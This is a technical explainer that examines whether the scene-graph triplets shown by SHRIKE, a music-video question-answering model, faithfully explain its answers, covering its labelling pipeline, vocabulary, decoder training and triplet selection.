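# Scene-graph triplets as a readable trace of how a video-and-audio question-answering model reasons

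## What a scene-graph trace is and what it is supposed to show

A scene-graph trace is a list of statements of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (person, play, piano), that people can read as an account of how a model answered a question about a picture or video. Some models produce such statements as an intermediate step, to give a rough description of the scene. Showing them next to the answer lets a user check them against the video and perhaps get an idea of why the model answered as it did.

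*Multi-Modal Scene Graph with Kolmogorov–Arnold Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (Qi, Fu et al., 2025) presents SHRIKE, a model that answers questions about musical performances. In one of the paper's examples, a piano begins and a flute joins in. The question is "What is the first instrument that comes in?", and SHRIKE correctly answers "piano". The statements it displays for this question include (person, play, piano) and (piano, louder than, flute).

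Both statements look relevant, but neither mentions time. A person could be playing a piano that came in second, and a piano can drown out a flute that started before it. So even here, where the model is right, it is unclear how the two statements relate to the answer.

### The task

Audio-visual question answering means answering a question about a video when the answer may depend on the picture, the sound or both. The benchmark behind the piano example is MUSIC-AVQA, introduced in *Learning to Answer Questions in Dynamic Audio-Visual Scenarios* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022). It contains 9,288 one-minute videos covering 22 instruments. The researchers took 7,422 from YouTube and synthesised the rest to get harder scenes with more instruments and sounds. Human annotators then watched the videos and filled in question templates, producing 45,867 questions with answers.

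Some of the questions need only the sound and some only the picture. The majority need both, and these come in five types:

- existential: is this sound from the instrument in the video?
- location: is the first sound coming from the instrument on the right?
- counting: how many cellos are sounding?
- comparative: is the instrument on the left louder than the one on the right?
- temporal: what is the first instrument that comes in?

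A model picks its answer from a fixed list of 42: the 22 instruments, 12 counts, six locations, and yes or no. Picking at random would be right about 2.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained a version of their model on the questions alone, with no picture or sound, it still scored about 54%, because common sense and regularities in the questions are enough to answer many of them. SHRIKE, with all of its inputs, scores 78.14%. Many right answers on this benchmark therefore need no evidence from the video, and a model could reach one without such evidence and still display true statements beside it.

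### Four terms from machine learning

Li and colleagues' own model is simple enough to show the parts that most such systems share.

An *encoder* is a network that turns a piece of input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a *feature vector*. One encoder in Li and colleagues' model turns each second of sound into 128 numbers, which a further layer expands to 512 to match the length of the picture vectors. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, so a person couldn't tell from looking at them that, for example, a piano was playing.

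*Attention* sets how much each vector counts. The model compares the vector for the question with the vector for each second of video and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the video vectors into a single vector, so the seconds that match the question well contribute the most.

In the last step, a *classifier* takes the final vector, gives each of the 42 answers a probability, and picks the most probable one.

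Everything the model computes between the video and the answer is therefore numerical. A common way to show some of this computation is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks which regions of a picture counted most. The colours can come from attention weights or from other measures of how strongly each region affected the output. A trace instead shows some of the computation as statements in words.

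### Where the statements come from

Researchers call a statement such as (person, play, piano) a *triplet*. A *scene graph* is the set of triplets that describes one image or one stretch of video. In a diagram of the graph, things are nodes and relations are arrows between them. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog, which have the same two nodes and the same relation and differ only in the direction of the arrow.

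Scene graphs entered computer vision as a tool for image search. In *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs*, Johnson, Krishna and colleagues (2015) wanted to support searches such as a man holding a fish and wearing a hat on a white boat, which a popular search engine of the time handled badly. Computer graphics already made wide use of graphs to describe scenes with many parts. Johnson and colleagues adapted the idea to photographs and had crowd workers write graphs for 5,000 of them. They also considered plain text, but describing one photograph of a girl on a tennis court in the detail they wanted took a full paragraph. A program would then have had to work out which words referred to the same thing and which part of the picture each one described. A graph avoids this because each thing appears once, with its relations attached to it.

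Visual Genome applied the approach to 108,249 images, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relations in each. Three years later, *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) used those graphs to generate questions. Its question generator walks through an image's graph and fills in question templates with what it finds. From (girl, eating, cake), it can replace the cake with a plausible wrong object and produce "Is the girl eating ice cream?", to which the answer is no. It made 22 million questions about 113,000 images this way. Each question comes with a small program listing the steps through the graph to the answer, so the graph is sufficient for answering by construction. A graph that a model writes for a video may not be sufficient for questions that someone else writes.

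*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes an early interface that showed users a scene graph for questions about still images. It kept only the objects in regions with high attention weights. The graph came from Visual Genome, so people had written the words and the model only determined which objects appeared. A user could learn what human annotators had said about the regions the model weighted most, but not whether the model had encoded any of that information.

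In SHRIKE, the model itself produces the triplets. Qi and colleagues cut each one-minute video into ten six-second *segments*, and the model predicts a scene graph for each segment from both picture and sound, so the graph can include relations like "louder than". A selection step then scores the triplets against the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The *trace* is the final set of triplets shown to a person as an account of how the model reached its answer.

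Segments could restore the order of events in the piano example. Suppose the graph for the first segment contains (person, play, piano) and nothing about a flute being played, and the graph for a later segment also contains (person, play, flute). A reader who sees the two graphs in order can tell which instrument came in first, but a reader who sees only a pooled list of selected triplets cannot. The triplet (piano, louder than, flute) is especially weak evidence here because, in SHRIKE's vocabulary, that relation compares two instruments that are both sounding, so it describes a moment after both have come in.

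### Why people prefer words to heat maps

Chang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs*, call scene graphs a more explicit and easier-to-understand way to represent objects and their relations. By contrast, a highlight over the keyboard in the piano video would show a viewer that this region mattered, but not whether the network had registered a piano, a pair of moving hands, or just a large black object of the kind that often goes with the answer "piano".

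Heat maps have long been criticized for showing which part of an image matters without explaining why. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows heat maps for a single image under the labels of a dog and a musical instrument, and points out that nothing in them accounts for either label. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as split between methods that locate the important region without naming what is in it and methods that name a concept without locating it. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a user of a bird-identification app who was shown heat maps asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Participants liked explanations built from named features of the bird much better, partly because birders teach each other in those terms, though some found them overwhelming.

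Some evidence goes beyond preference, though all of it comes from still images. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment on pictures with a caption printed at the bottom. One model relied on the caption and another on the object in the picture, and 50 people tried to tell which was which. With heat maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give, while almost everyone did with scores for named concepts. The test favored named concepts because there were only two candidate explanations and both had names. People would do less well with a trace whose vocabulary lacks the thing the model relied on.

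Heat maps did no better in question answering about images. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicting whether a model would answer correctly were right 57.18% of the time without an explanation and 56.87% with an attention map. They tended to trust the model when the map highlighted a sensible region, but the model was often wrong in those cases too. Putting the explanation in words doesn't prevent this mistake, because (person, play, piano) looks sensible beside the answer "piano" however the model reached it.

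Structured explanations can also take longer to read. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes graphs that show several alternative explanations of one classification, and what happens to the output when parts of the image are removed. The graphs improved users' understanding of the model, but people needed 70% more time with them than with heat maps. An earlier version took even longer to read and brought no improvement. Those graphs link image patches, whereas a scene graph links named things, so the figures may not carry over to triplets. Still, SHRIKE has ten scene graphs for each minute of video, and showing all of them would be a lot to read.

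### True, convincing, or the reason for the answer

People who praise or criticise a trace often confuse three properties. A trace is *correct* if its triplets are true of the video, *plausible* if they look convincing to a person, and *faithful* if they reflect what produced the answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about models that process text, is the usual source for the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Triplets must also be judged on correctness because they are claims about the world. The triplet (person, play, piano) is either true or false of the video, whereas a heat map over a piano is neither.

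A variation on the piano example shows how a triplet can be correct and plausible without being faithful. Suppose SHRIKE answered "piano" because that is often the right answer to questions worded like this one, or because information about the opening notes reached the classifier without passing through the triplets. The triplet (person, play, piano) would still be true, and most people would still accept it as the reason, but it would not be why SHRIKE gave that answer.

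Suppose the flautist sits silently with the flute raised while the piano begins. The model's graph for that segment contains (person, play, flute), which leads the model to answer "flute". The triplet is false, but it is faithful because it shows what led to the answer, so it helps someone repairing the model find the mistake. It may also convince a user who did not listen closely.

A triplet can also be true and faithful but implausible. If the louder instrument tends to play first in the training videos, a model could learn that link and use (piano, louder than, flute) to conclude that the piano came in first. Most careful readers would reject that reason. This is conjecture about SHRIKE, but statistical shortcuts like this are common in question-answering models.

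Qi and colleagues move between these properties when they interpret their examples. For the question of which instrument sounds at the same time as the flute, SHRIKE predicts (person, play, flute) and (person, play, cello), and they write that this directly supports answering the question. The answer does follow from the two triplets when both hold in the same segment, but it is a further claim that the network computed its answer from them. In another example SHRIKE answers incorrectly, and they attribute the error to loudness comparisons missing from the graph. That explanation may be right, but it assumes that the answer depended on the triplets.

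Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human evaluators instead measure plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "interpretable by design", a description that fits a model with triplets inside it, as a claim that still needs testing. They note that researchers once said the same of attention, before later work cast doubt on it. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

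Evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model, such as changing a triplet and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of expecting a yes or no. Every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model did on some inputs. For SHRIKE, this might mean measuring faithfulness separately for each question type, since its triplets could strongly affect answers about which of two instruments is louder but hardly affect answers about which started playing first.

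## Deciding what the triplets can say, and labelling the videos

A trace can contain only triplets that the model has a label for. Before training SHRIKE, Qi and colleagues had to choose a vocabulary and then label every video with it. Both steps limit what a user can learn from the trace.

### SHRIKE's vocabulary

The vocabulary has 25 entity categories: the 22 instruments in MUSIC-AVQA, "other instrument" for any instrument outside that list, "person", and "scene", which stands for the whole picture. Six relations connect the entities. "Left", "middle" and "right" give an instrument's horizontal position in the picture. "Play" and "hold" link a person to an instrument, and "louder" compares two instruments.

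If any entity could go on either side of any relation, there would be 25 × 6 × 25 = 3,750 triplets, most of them nonsense such as (scene, hold, person). Qi and colleagues allow only three forms, which leaves 644:

| Form | Possible triplets | Labels in the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| (instrument, left / middle / right, scene) | 3 × 23 = 69 | 193,754 |
| (person, play / hold, instrument) | 2 × 23 = 46 | 188,884 |
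| (instrument, louder than, instrument) | 23 × 23 = 529 | 76,764 |

The total is 644 only if the 529 comparisons include those between two instruments of the same category, such as (violin, louder than, violin). That triplet is true whenever two violins play at different volumes, but it doesn't identify the louder one. Segments with no valid triplet get a further label, "nothing", which brings the number of labels to 645.

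The choice between "play" and "hold" depends on the sound, because a silent flautist with the flute raised can look just like one who is playing. Qi and colleagues use "play" only when the instrument can be heard, and "hold" when there is physical contact but the instrument can't be heard.

This rule suits the benchmark, which often asks which instruments are sounding and includes videos that deliberately mismatch picture and sound. For some of the synthetic videos, Li and colleagues put two performances side by side and kept the sound of only one. The muted performer's hands keep moving, but under SHRIKE's definitions the correct label is "hold". A reader needs to know these definitions to understand the trace, because (person, hold, piano) means that someone is touching a piano that makes no sound.

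### How AI models labelled the videos

Qi and colleagues used AI models for most of the labelling, whereas human annotators wrote the graphs in Visual Genome. The models took about three minutes per video on eight graphics cards. The revised paper describes three stages, followed by checks.

First, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) lists every person and instrument in the whole video, giving each a number, a category and a confidence score. The prompt instructs the model to list two instruments of the same kind separately and to keep their numbers the same when the camera cuts away and back. It also describes how to tell easily confused instruments apart, such as a violin and an erhu, a Chinese two-stringed fiddle.

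Next, MiniCPM-o 2.6, an omni-modal large language model (one that takes text, images, video and sound as input), drafts a scene graph for each six-second segment. It receives the entity list, one frame from the middle of the segment and one second of sound, so the drafts for a one-minute video use ten frames and ten seconds of audio. Under the prompt's rules, sound takes priority if it conflicts with the picture about whether someone is playing. Every visible instrument must get exactly one position, and a person stays in the graph only if the model confirms that they are playing or holding something. The model may include at most one "louder" triplet per segment and must drop anything with a confidence below 0.5.

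Qwen3-Omni, a larger omni-modal model, then takes the full minute of video and audio and rewrites all ten graphs in one pass, using the drafts only for reference. It can correct a draft that missed a flute because the flautist was taking a breath during the sampled second. The model writes its reasoning before the graphs, but Qi and colleagues discard it, so the finished dataset has no record of why a label changed.

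The refinement matters because MiniCPM-o is unreliable at describing picture and sound together. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAVU*, tested it on 200 first-person videos of everyday activities. They had it describe the picture and the sound separately, then both at once, and checked whether the joint description kept the details from the separate ones. The error rate was 68.2% for sounds and 31.2% for visual details, because the model left things out or linked sounds to the wrong events. Qwen2.5-Omni, a predecessor of the model that refines SHRIKE's labels, did somewhat better, at 54.3% and 25.4%. Musical performances may be easier, since most of the sound comes from instruments in view. Still, the results are a reason to label picture and sound separately before combining them, as Seth and colleagues then did.

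After the refinement, a program checks the format of the graphs. It sends incomplete output back to Qwen3-Omni and discards any triplet that is not among the 644. It also replaces names outside the vocabulary, turning "viola" into "violin" and "electric guitar" into "acoustic guitar". These replacements make the labels uniform, but they also make some of them false. A duet for violin and viola could be labelled (violin, louder than, violin), which doesn't show which instrument was louder, as the original names would have.

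Finally, a language model compares the graphs with the benchmark's questions and answers, and human experts inspect and correct a sample. Qi and colleagues report that training on the corrected labels raised SHRIKE's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The first version of their paper had no "other instrument" category and relied on MiniCPM-o alone. Its prompt required at least four audio and four visual triplets per clip, which is more than there are true ones to list for a solo.

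### Checking the labels against the answers

Comparing the labels with the benchmark's question-answer pairs could let the answers shape the labels. Suppose the graph for a video contains (piano, louder than, violin), but the benchmark's answer to "Is the piano louder than the violin?" is "no". If the comparison leads to the triplet being removed or reversed, the label agrees with the answer because it was changed to match. SHRIKE then learns from such labels, so when its traces later fit the benchmark's answers, some of that fit may come from the comparison and not from anything the model picked up in the video.

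Qi and colleagues reply that they use the pairs only as evidence of consistency after a model has generated a graph, never as input. This rules out the most direct problem, in which a model that knows the answer writes triplets to support it. Other projects accept that risk. *LatentOmni* (2026), for example, prompts a model with the question-answer pair and an instruction to describe the part of the video that contains the relevant information.

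But a check done afterwards can still bring information from the answers into the labels, since it affects which triplets are kept. Each video has about five questions, and a doubtful triplet gets the extra check only if it bears on one of them. The labels could then look more accurate on the benchmark's questions than they would on new ones.

In the first version, Qi and colleagues also argued that the labels from MiniCPM-o are unlikely to leak many answers, because the model answers only about 40% of the benchmark's questions correctly by itself. That argument doesn't apply to the later check, which uses the recorded answers themselves.

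However, the answers are a good source of corrections. Li and colleagues accepted an answer only after annotators had chosen it twice. When an answer conflicts with a machine-made label, the answer is probably right more often than not. So the check probably makes the labels more accurate but less independent of the answers. Restricting it to the training questions would keep most of the benefit without letting the test answers influence the labels.

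### What the finished labels contain

The finished dataset has 461,292 triplets for 92,880 segments, or 4.97 per segment. A duet should give five (two positions, two "play" triplets and one "louder"), and duets make up 71.7% of the real videos in the benchmark, so this average is plausible. But the counts for the three forms add up to 459,402, which is 1,890 short of the published total. The total may also include most of the labels for the 1,896 segments marked "nothing", though that is six more than the shortfall.

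The labels are very uneven. Loudness comparisons make up 82% of the possible triplets but only about 17% of the labels, and 84 of the 644 possible triplets never occur. SHRIKE therefore has few or no examples to learn from for many pairs of instruments.

The imbalance between "play" and "hold" is far greater, with 188,324 "play" labels and 560 "hold" labels. That averages about 8,200 examples of playing and 24 of holding for each of the 23 instrument categories. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the drafting stage, which filters for people who are performing.

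The synthetic videos suggest that the labels miss many silent performers. Li and colleagues' procedure yields about 500 side-by-side videos made from solos, each with one performer whose sound is missing. At ten segments per video, that should give roughly 5,000 segments in which "hold" is the right label, nearly nine times as many as are labelled "hold" in the whole dataset. The labelling models must have either marked most of these performers as playing, in which case SHRIKE learned from false labels, or left them out, in which case a reader cannot treat the absence of a "hold" triplet as evidence that nobody was sitting silently with an instrument.

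SHRIKE can still produce the label. In one published example, it correctly predicts (person, hold, flute) for a moment in the middle of a video when the flautist isn't playing. But with so few examples to learn from, it probably doesn't do this reliably.

### Questions that the triplets cannot settle

Even perfect labels would leave some of the benchmark's questions open. The cases below are inferences from the published design, not measured failures.

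One of them is "Which clarinet makes the sound first?", the question Qi and colleagues use to motivate their model. They argue that blended sound makes this hard to answer by ear, and that knowing how the scene is arranged can help. Suppose there are two clarinets, and the one on the left starts. The correct triplets for the first segment are (clarinet, left, scene), (clarinet, right, scene) and (person, play, clarinet). A reader can tell that there is a clarinet on each side and that someone is playing one, but not which one. When the other clarinet comes in later, the only new triplet might be (clarinet, louder than, clarinet), which doesn't help either.

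The labelling models could keep the clarinets apart because the entity list gives each instrument its own number. The 645 final labels name only categories, so they lose this distinction. SHRIKE's internal vectors might still preserve it, in which case the model could answer correctly using information missing from its trace.

The same problem affects counting. Qi and colleagues store each segment's labels as a set of triplets. If this removes duplicates, three violinists playing together produce a single (person, play, violin) triplet, and a reader cannot tell how many violins are playing.

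Numbering the instruments would solve this, but it would make the vocabulary much larger. Allowing two instruments per category would give 46 instruments to name, and therefore 3 × 46 = 138 positions, 2 × 46 = 92 actions and 46 × 45 = 2,070 comparisons, or 2,300 triplets in all. *Listen, See and Track* (2026), a benchmark for omni-modal models, starts from individual sources and describes each by its sound, appearance, motion and relations to others. Some of its questions require a model to track a source after it has gone out of view.

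The graphs also lose the order of events within a segment. If a piano enters one second into a segment and a flute enters two seconds later, both belong to the same graph, which doesn't show which came first. If the first entry is equally likely to fall anywhere in a six-second segment, the chance that an entry two seconds later falls in the same segment is (6 − 2)/6, or two in three. Short pauses can get lost as well. If a trumpet rests for three seconds but plays for the rest of the segment, the label may still be "play", and ten such labels in a row would wrongly suggest that the trumpet never stopped.

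A newer system gives some idea of how much timing matters on this benchmark. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (Dehdashti, 2026) connects a speech-recognition encoder to a vision-language model, without triplets. Averaged over three training runs, it correctly answers 96.0% of the 7,402 test questions whose videos were available. Versions that stored the sound in steps of about 0.94 seconds scored between 95.9% and 97.3%, while one with steps of about 1.9 seconds scored 70.5%. Dehdashti trained each version once, and the audio length or the number of steps changed along with the step length, so timing may not account for the whole difference. Even the weaker version's steps were less than a third as long as SHRIKE's segments.

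The rest of SHRIKE receives one video frame per second, so the model may have more precise timing information than its trace can show.

Loudness is hard to capture when more than two instruments play. To show that a piano is the loudest of three instruments, a graph needs two comparisons, one with each of the others, but the drafting prompt allows only one. Some of the finished labels must exceed this limit, because the 76,764 "louder" triplets come from 6,718 videos with at most 67,180 segments in total. Qwen3-Omni presumably added the extra comparisons when it rewrote the drafts. The average could still be as low as 1.14 per segment, so many larger ensembles may lack the comparisons needed to identify the loudest instrument.

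SHRIKE's triplets lack the vocabulary to answer five of the 33 question templates that Li and colleagues wrote. Three ask which of two instruments is more rhythmic, one asks whether there is a voiceover, and one asks where the performance takes place. The selection step still returns triplets for these questions, but those triplets cannot support an answer.

### What a larger vocabulary gains and costs

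Dropping the fixed vocabulary can cover more questions. The context graph in *EgoAVU* uses free text for actions, objects and sounds. A language model builds the graph from written descriptions of a video and sorts its contents into four groups: objects the person handles, objects in the background, sounds with an identifiable source and sounds whose source is out of view. For example, when someone turns on a tap, the graph lists "water flowing sound" with turning on the tap as its source, and includes which description the evidence came from.

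This format can express things that SHRIKE's triplets cannot. In some of the synthetic music videos, two instruments are audible but only one is visible. If the unseen one is a flute, SHRIKE has no triplet for the fact that it is sounding. The flute can appear only in a comparison of loudness or in a "play" triplet, which must include a player even though none is visible. A context graph could list it under background sounds.

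Seth and colleagues use the graph to help a language model write captions. On 200 clips, they found errors in 41.0% of captions written without the graph and 10.5% of those written with it. This is good evidence that organising the information first helps a model combine picture and sound. It doesn't show that a graph like this would explain a model's answers, since the captions are training material, not answers to users' questions.

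Free text also takes more work to verify. A program can easily check whether (person, play, flute) is in SHRIKE's vocabulary and whether it matches a reference label, but it needs a language model or a person to decide whether "water flowing sound" and "tap running" describe the same event. Annotators spent about 225 hours reviewing the 3,000 question-answer pairs generated for Seth and colleagues' benchmark, and changed 50.8% of them.

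A larger fixed vocabulary is a compromise between the two. In their revised paper, Qi and colleagues use 36 objects and 13 relations to extend SHRIKE to *WorldSense* (2025), a benchmark of 1,662 clips that contain speech, music and environmental sounds. The clips cover 67 subcategories from areas as different as sports, films and daily life, which leaves only about one object name for every two subcategories. The names must therefore either be very general or leave out much of what appears in the clips.

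Even this vocabulary allows up to 36 × 13 × 36 = 16,848 triplets before ruling out combinations that don't make sense. The music dataset has about 716 labels for each possible triplet. WorldSense would have about five, if its clips had as many labels each as the music videos. Excluding some combinations, as the music vocabulary does, would raise that figure, but many triplets would still be too rare to learn well. The clips are also longer than the music videos, at 141 seconds on average. Six-second segments would give a reader about 24 graphs per clip, while ten segments of about 14 seconds each would hide even more of the order of events.

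For the music questions, adding one relation might be more useful than adding many new objects. A relation such as "starts before" would add another 529 triplets, and (piano, starts before, flute) would directly support the answer to "What is the first instrument that comes in?" But a triplet this close to the question is almost the answer itself. The labelling models would have to get the order right, and if someone then corrected their labels against the benchmark's answers, SHRIKE would in effect be learning those answers.

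## Generating the triplets and selecting those relevant to a question

In SHRIKE, a part of the network called the graph decoder predicts the triplets for each segment without access to the question, which is used only at the selection step.

### From video and sound to triplets

The decoder takes features from ready-made encoders. VGGish, a network for classifying sounds, encodes the audio. CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, encodes the video frames with one network and the question with the other. Qi and colleagues keep these encoders *frozen*, meaning that training SHRIKE doesn't change them. CLIP produces one vector for each whole frame and several for patches of it. Linear layers convert all the vectors to the same length, D = 512.

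The decoder then mixes sound and picture through attention. *Self-attention* compares the vectors in one list with each other, while *cross-attention* uses each vector in one list to weight and average those in a second list. With V for the frame vectors, A for the sound vectors and P for the patch vectors, the formulas are:

- V′ = V + self(V) + cross(V | A)
- A′ = A + self(A) + cross(A | V)
- F = cross([V′, A′] | P)

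Here cross(V | A) compares V with A and averages A, and [V′, A′] joins the two lists. The first two formulas add the output of attention to the original vectors. The third doesn't include the original vectors, so if it is complete, F consists entirely of averaged picture patches, and the sound affects only the weight of each patch. F would then reflect only indirectly that, for example, a piano is louder than a flute. Many implementations of cross-attention add the original vectors even when the formula omits them, and SHRIKE's may do the same.

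The triplets come from learned vectors that Qi and colleagues call relationship queries, apparently 12 per segment. Each query is like a slot that can hold a triplet or stay empty. A slot starts out the same for every video, apart from an added code for its position in time. Three Transformer layers (blocks of attention followed by a small network) then fill it with information from F. The result for each slot is a *triplet feature*, a vector of 512 numbers.

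A two-layer network takes each triplet feature and assigns a probability to every label in the vocabulary. The most probable one is the *triplet label*, such as (person, play, piano). The formulas for selecting triplets and answering questions use the features, not the labels, so SHRIKE needs this network only to train the decoder and to show people a trace.

The label network treats each whole triplet as a single class, rather than first finding a person and a flute and then deciding how they are related. Training therefore penalizes mistaking (person, play, flute) for (person, hold, flute) as much as mistaking it for (tuba, left, scene). The trace also shows only the most probable triplet for each slot, so if a slot gives (person, play, flute) a probability of 0.45 and (person, hold, flute) 0.44, only the first appears.

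A triplet's place in the trace is an imperfect guide to its timing. F covers the whole video, and the formula does not restrict a slot to its own segment. Training penalises a slot for producing a triplet that belongs to a different segment, which encourages the decoder to keep the segments' triplets separate. But a feature from the first segment could still contain information about a flute that enters half a minute later.

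Much of this design comes from a model for silent video. *Learning Situation Hyper-Graphs for Video Question Answering* (Khan, Kuehne and colleagues, 2023) trained that model to predict actions as well as triplets. The model has the same learned slots, treats each triplet as one class and uses a two-layer network to predict the labels. It has three action slots and eight relation slots for each of 16 time steps. Increasing the relation slots to 12 changed validation accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. When the model answers a question, its only visual information is the predicted graph, whereas SHRIKE's answer classifier also receives picture and sound features.

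### How the slots learn their labels

The reference labels for a segment have no order, so no label belongs to a particular slot, and training must first pair slots with labels. Qi and colleagues do this with *Hungarian matching*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. Khan and colleagues, who adapted the method from the same work on object detection, define the cost of a pair as minus the probability that the model currently assigns to the label in that slot. Pairing a slot with "empty" has zero cost.

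Suppose there are only three slots and three labels, with these costs:

| | (person, play, piano) | (person, play, flute) | (piano, louder than, flute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Slot 2 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Slot 3 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The piano has the highest probability in both slot 1 and slot 2. If slot 1 is matched to the piano because its probability is higher than slot 2's, and slot 3 is matched to the comparison, slot 2 is left with the flute and the total cost is −0.60 − 0.05 − 0.40 = −1.05. Matching slot 2 to the piano and slot 1 to the flute lowers the total to −0.50 − 0.30 − 0.40 = −1.20, the lowest of the six possible pairings.

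Training then raises the probability that each slot gives to its assigned label. The loss for a slot is −ln p, where p is that probability, so it is 1.20 for slot 1, 0.69 for slot 2 and 0.92 for slot 3. Slot 1 has the largest loss, and training shifts its prediction from the piano towards the flute. This is how matching discourages two slots from producing the same triplet. Khan and colleagues found that matching each time step separately matters. In their example, matching across the whole video at once led to the same relation appearing several times in one frame.

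Discouraging duplicates also makes a trace less likely to help with counting. If the labels list (person, play, violin) only once for three violinists, any second slot that produces this triplet is trained toward a different target, usually "empty".

### Empty slots

Segments have about five labelled triplets on average, so about seven of the 12 slots should be empty. To stop these from dominating training, Qi and colleagues give an empty slot a weight of 0.3 in the loss and a real triplet a weight of 1.

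This weighting makes the decoder more likely to fill a slot. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a slot, one triplet is correct with probability p and otherwise the slot should be empty. To minimise the weighted loss, the decoder should give the triplet a probability of p / (p + 0.3(1 − p)). For p = 0.3, this is 0.30/0.51, or 59%. The triplet becomes the most probable label when p exceeds 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the calculation ignores how matching changes the targets during training. Still, the weighting should lead the decoder to list some triplets that are more likely to be false than true.

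For large ensembles, by contrast, 12 slots may be too few. Four different instruments, each with its own player, need 14 triplets: four for position, four for "play" and six to compare every pair. The decoder would have to omit some comparisons even if it had identified them all correctly.

### One graph for every question

Qi and colleagues train the decoder first, then freeze it and train the rest of the model to answer questions. The main text lists ten passes through the data for the first stage, but the supplement lists 15. One sentence in the first version of the paper describes the second stage as training the entire model end to end, but the decoder stays frozen according to both the overview and the supplement.

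They also leave the question out of the decoder's input, because the question's wording might bias the graph. A decoder that could read "Is the flute louder than the piano?" might learn to report a flute whenever a question mentions one. Without the question as input, SHRIKE's decoder produces the same full graph for all of the roughly five questions about each video, so a person could check it once for all of them. Freezing also keeps the labels attached to the features they were trained on, because errors in the answers don't change either one.

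Khan and colleagues also do not give the question to their graph decoder, but they train graph generation and question answering together, so the loss from wrong answers can change what the graph features contain. For one of their two benchmarks, they followed the usual practice of training a separate model for each type of question. The same video could then have different graphs depending on whether the question was about an interaction or a sequence of events.

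The drawback of SHRIKE's approach is that the decoder can't tailor its 12 slots to the question. If a question compares a cello with a tuba in a large ensemble, the decoder doesn't prioritize that comparison over others. If the decoder leaves it out, the selection step can't add it, because that step only chooses from what the decoder has produced.

### Scoring triplets against the question

The selection step is the only part of the trace that depends on the question. It takes the single vector q that CLIP produces for the whole question and compares it with each triplet feature f in a segment:

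weight of triplet i = exp(q · fᵢ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(q · fⱼ / √D)

The dot product q · f multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by √D keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries. The exponentials and the sum, together called a *softmax*, turn the scores into attention weights.

Vectors with only four numbers are enough to show the calculation. Let D = 4, so that √D = 2, and let the question vector be (2, 0, 1, 1):

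| Triplet | Feature | Dot product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (person, play, piano) | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| (person, play, flute) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.24 |
| (piano, left, scene) | (1, 2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.09 |

If the step kept two triplets, it would keep the first two.

The weights show only how the triplets in one segment compare with each other. If the three scores were −4, −5 and −6, the weights would be the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An irrelevant triplet can therefore get a weight of 0.67 if the others in its segment score lower. A feature's score depends on its size as well as its direction. Tripling every number in the last feature would raise its score from 2 to 6 and put it first, unless the network rescales its features to a common size, as many do.

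SHRIKE applies the formula to each segment separately and keeps the same number of slots from each. It therefore doesn't favor the opening segments when the question is "What is the first instrument that comes in?", even though they are most likely to contain the evidence.

### How much the selection leaves out

Qi and colleagues' formula keeps the top ten triplet features within each segment, although one sentence in their paper describes selecting segments. The ten must be chosen from all 12 slots, including empty ones, because a typical segment has only about five real triplets.

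The selection keeps ten of 12 slots, so in a segment with five real triplets, at least three stay however badly they score. If the scores were random, each triplet would have an 83% chance of staying, and all five would stay about 32% of the time. If the scores always ranked empty slots last, all five would stay. A reader who sees (person, play, piano) among the selected triplets therefore learns very little about whether it is relevant to the question.

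The traces for two questions about the same video, such as "Where is the loudest instrument?" and "How many instruments are sounding?", must also be similar, because any two sets of ten slots out of 12 have at least eight in common.

The paper reports accuracy for two sizes of selection and for a version without it, in which all 12 features presumably go on to the rest of the model. The middle columns below assume five real triplets in a segment:

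| Slots kept | Real triplets certain to stay | Average number staying if scores are random | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 1 | 3.3 | 77.69% |
| 10 of 12 | 3 | 4.2 | 78.14% |
| No selection | 5 | 5 | 77.84% |

Accuracy is 0.30 percentage points higher when selecting ten than when not selecting at all, and 0.15 points lower when selecting eight. On the 7,402 test questions that Dehdashti used, 0.30 points would be about 22 questions. Qi and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting, and a difference this small could come from the random starting point of training. Dropping a few slots seems to do little harm, but these results are weak evidence that the selection finds what matters for a question. Measuring how much the whole graph contributes would take a different comparison.

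A much smaller selection would make a trace easier to read and would be a stricter test of the scores. If SHRIKE kept only two slots per segment and still answered just as well, the scores would have to be identifying useful triplets.

### How the scores are trained

How much a reader can learn from a score also depends on how training shapes it. The paper doesn't explain this, but Qi and colleagues link to a code repository where a reader could look.

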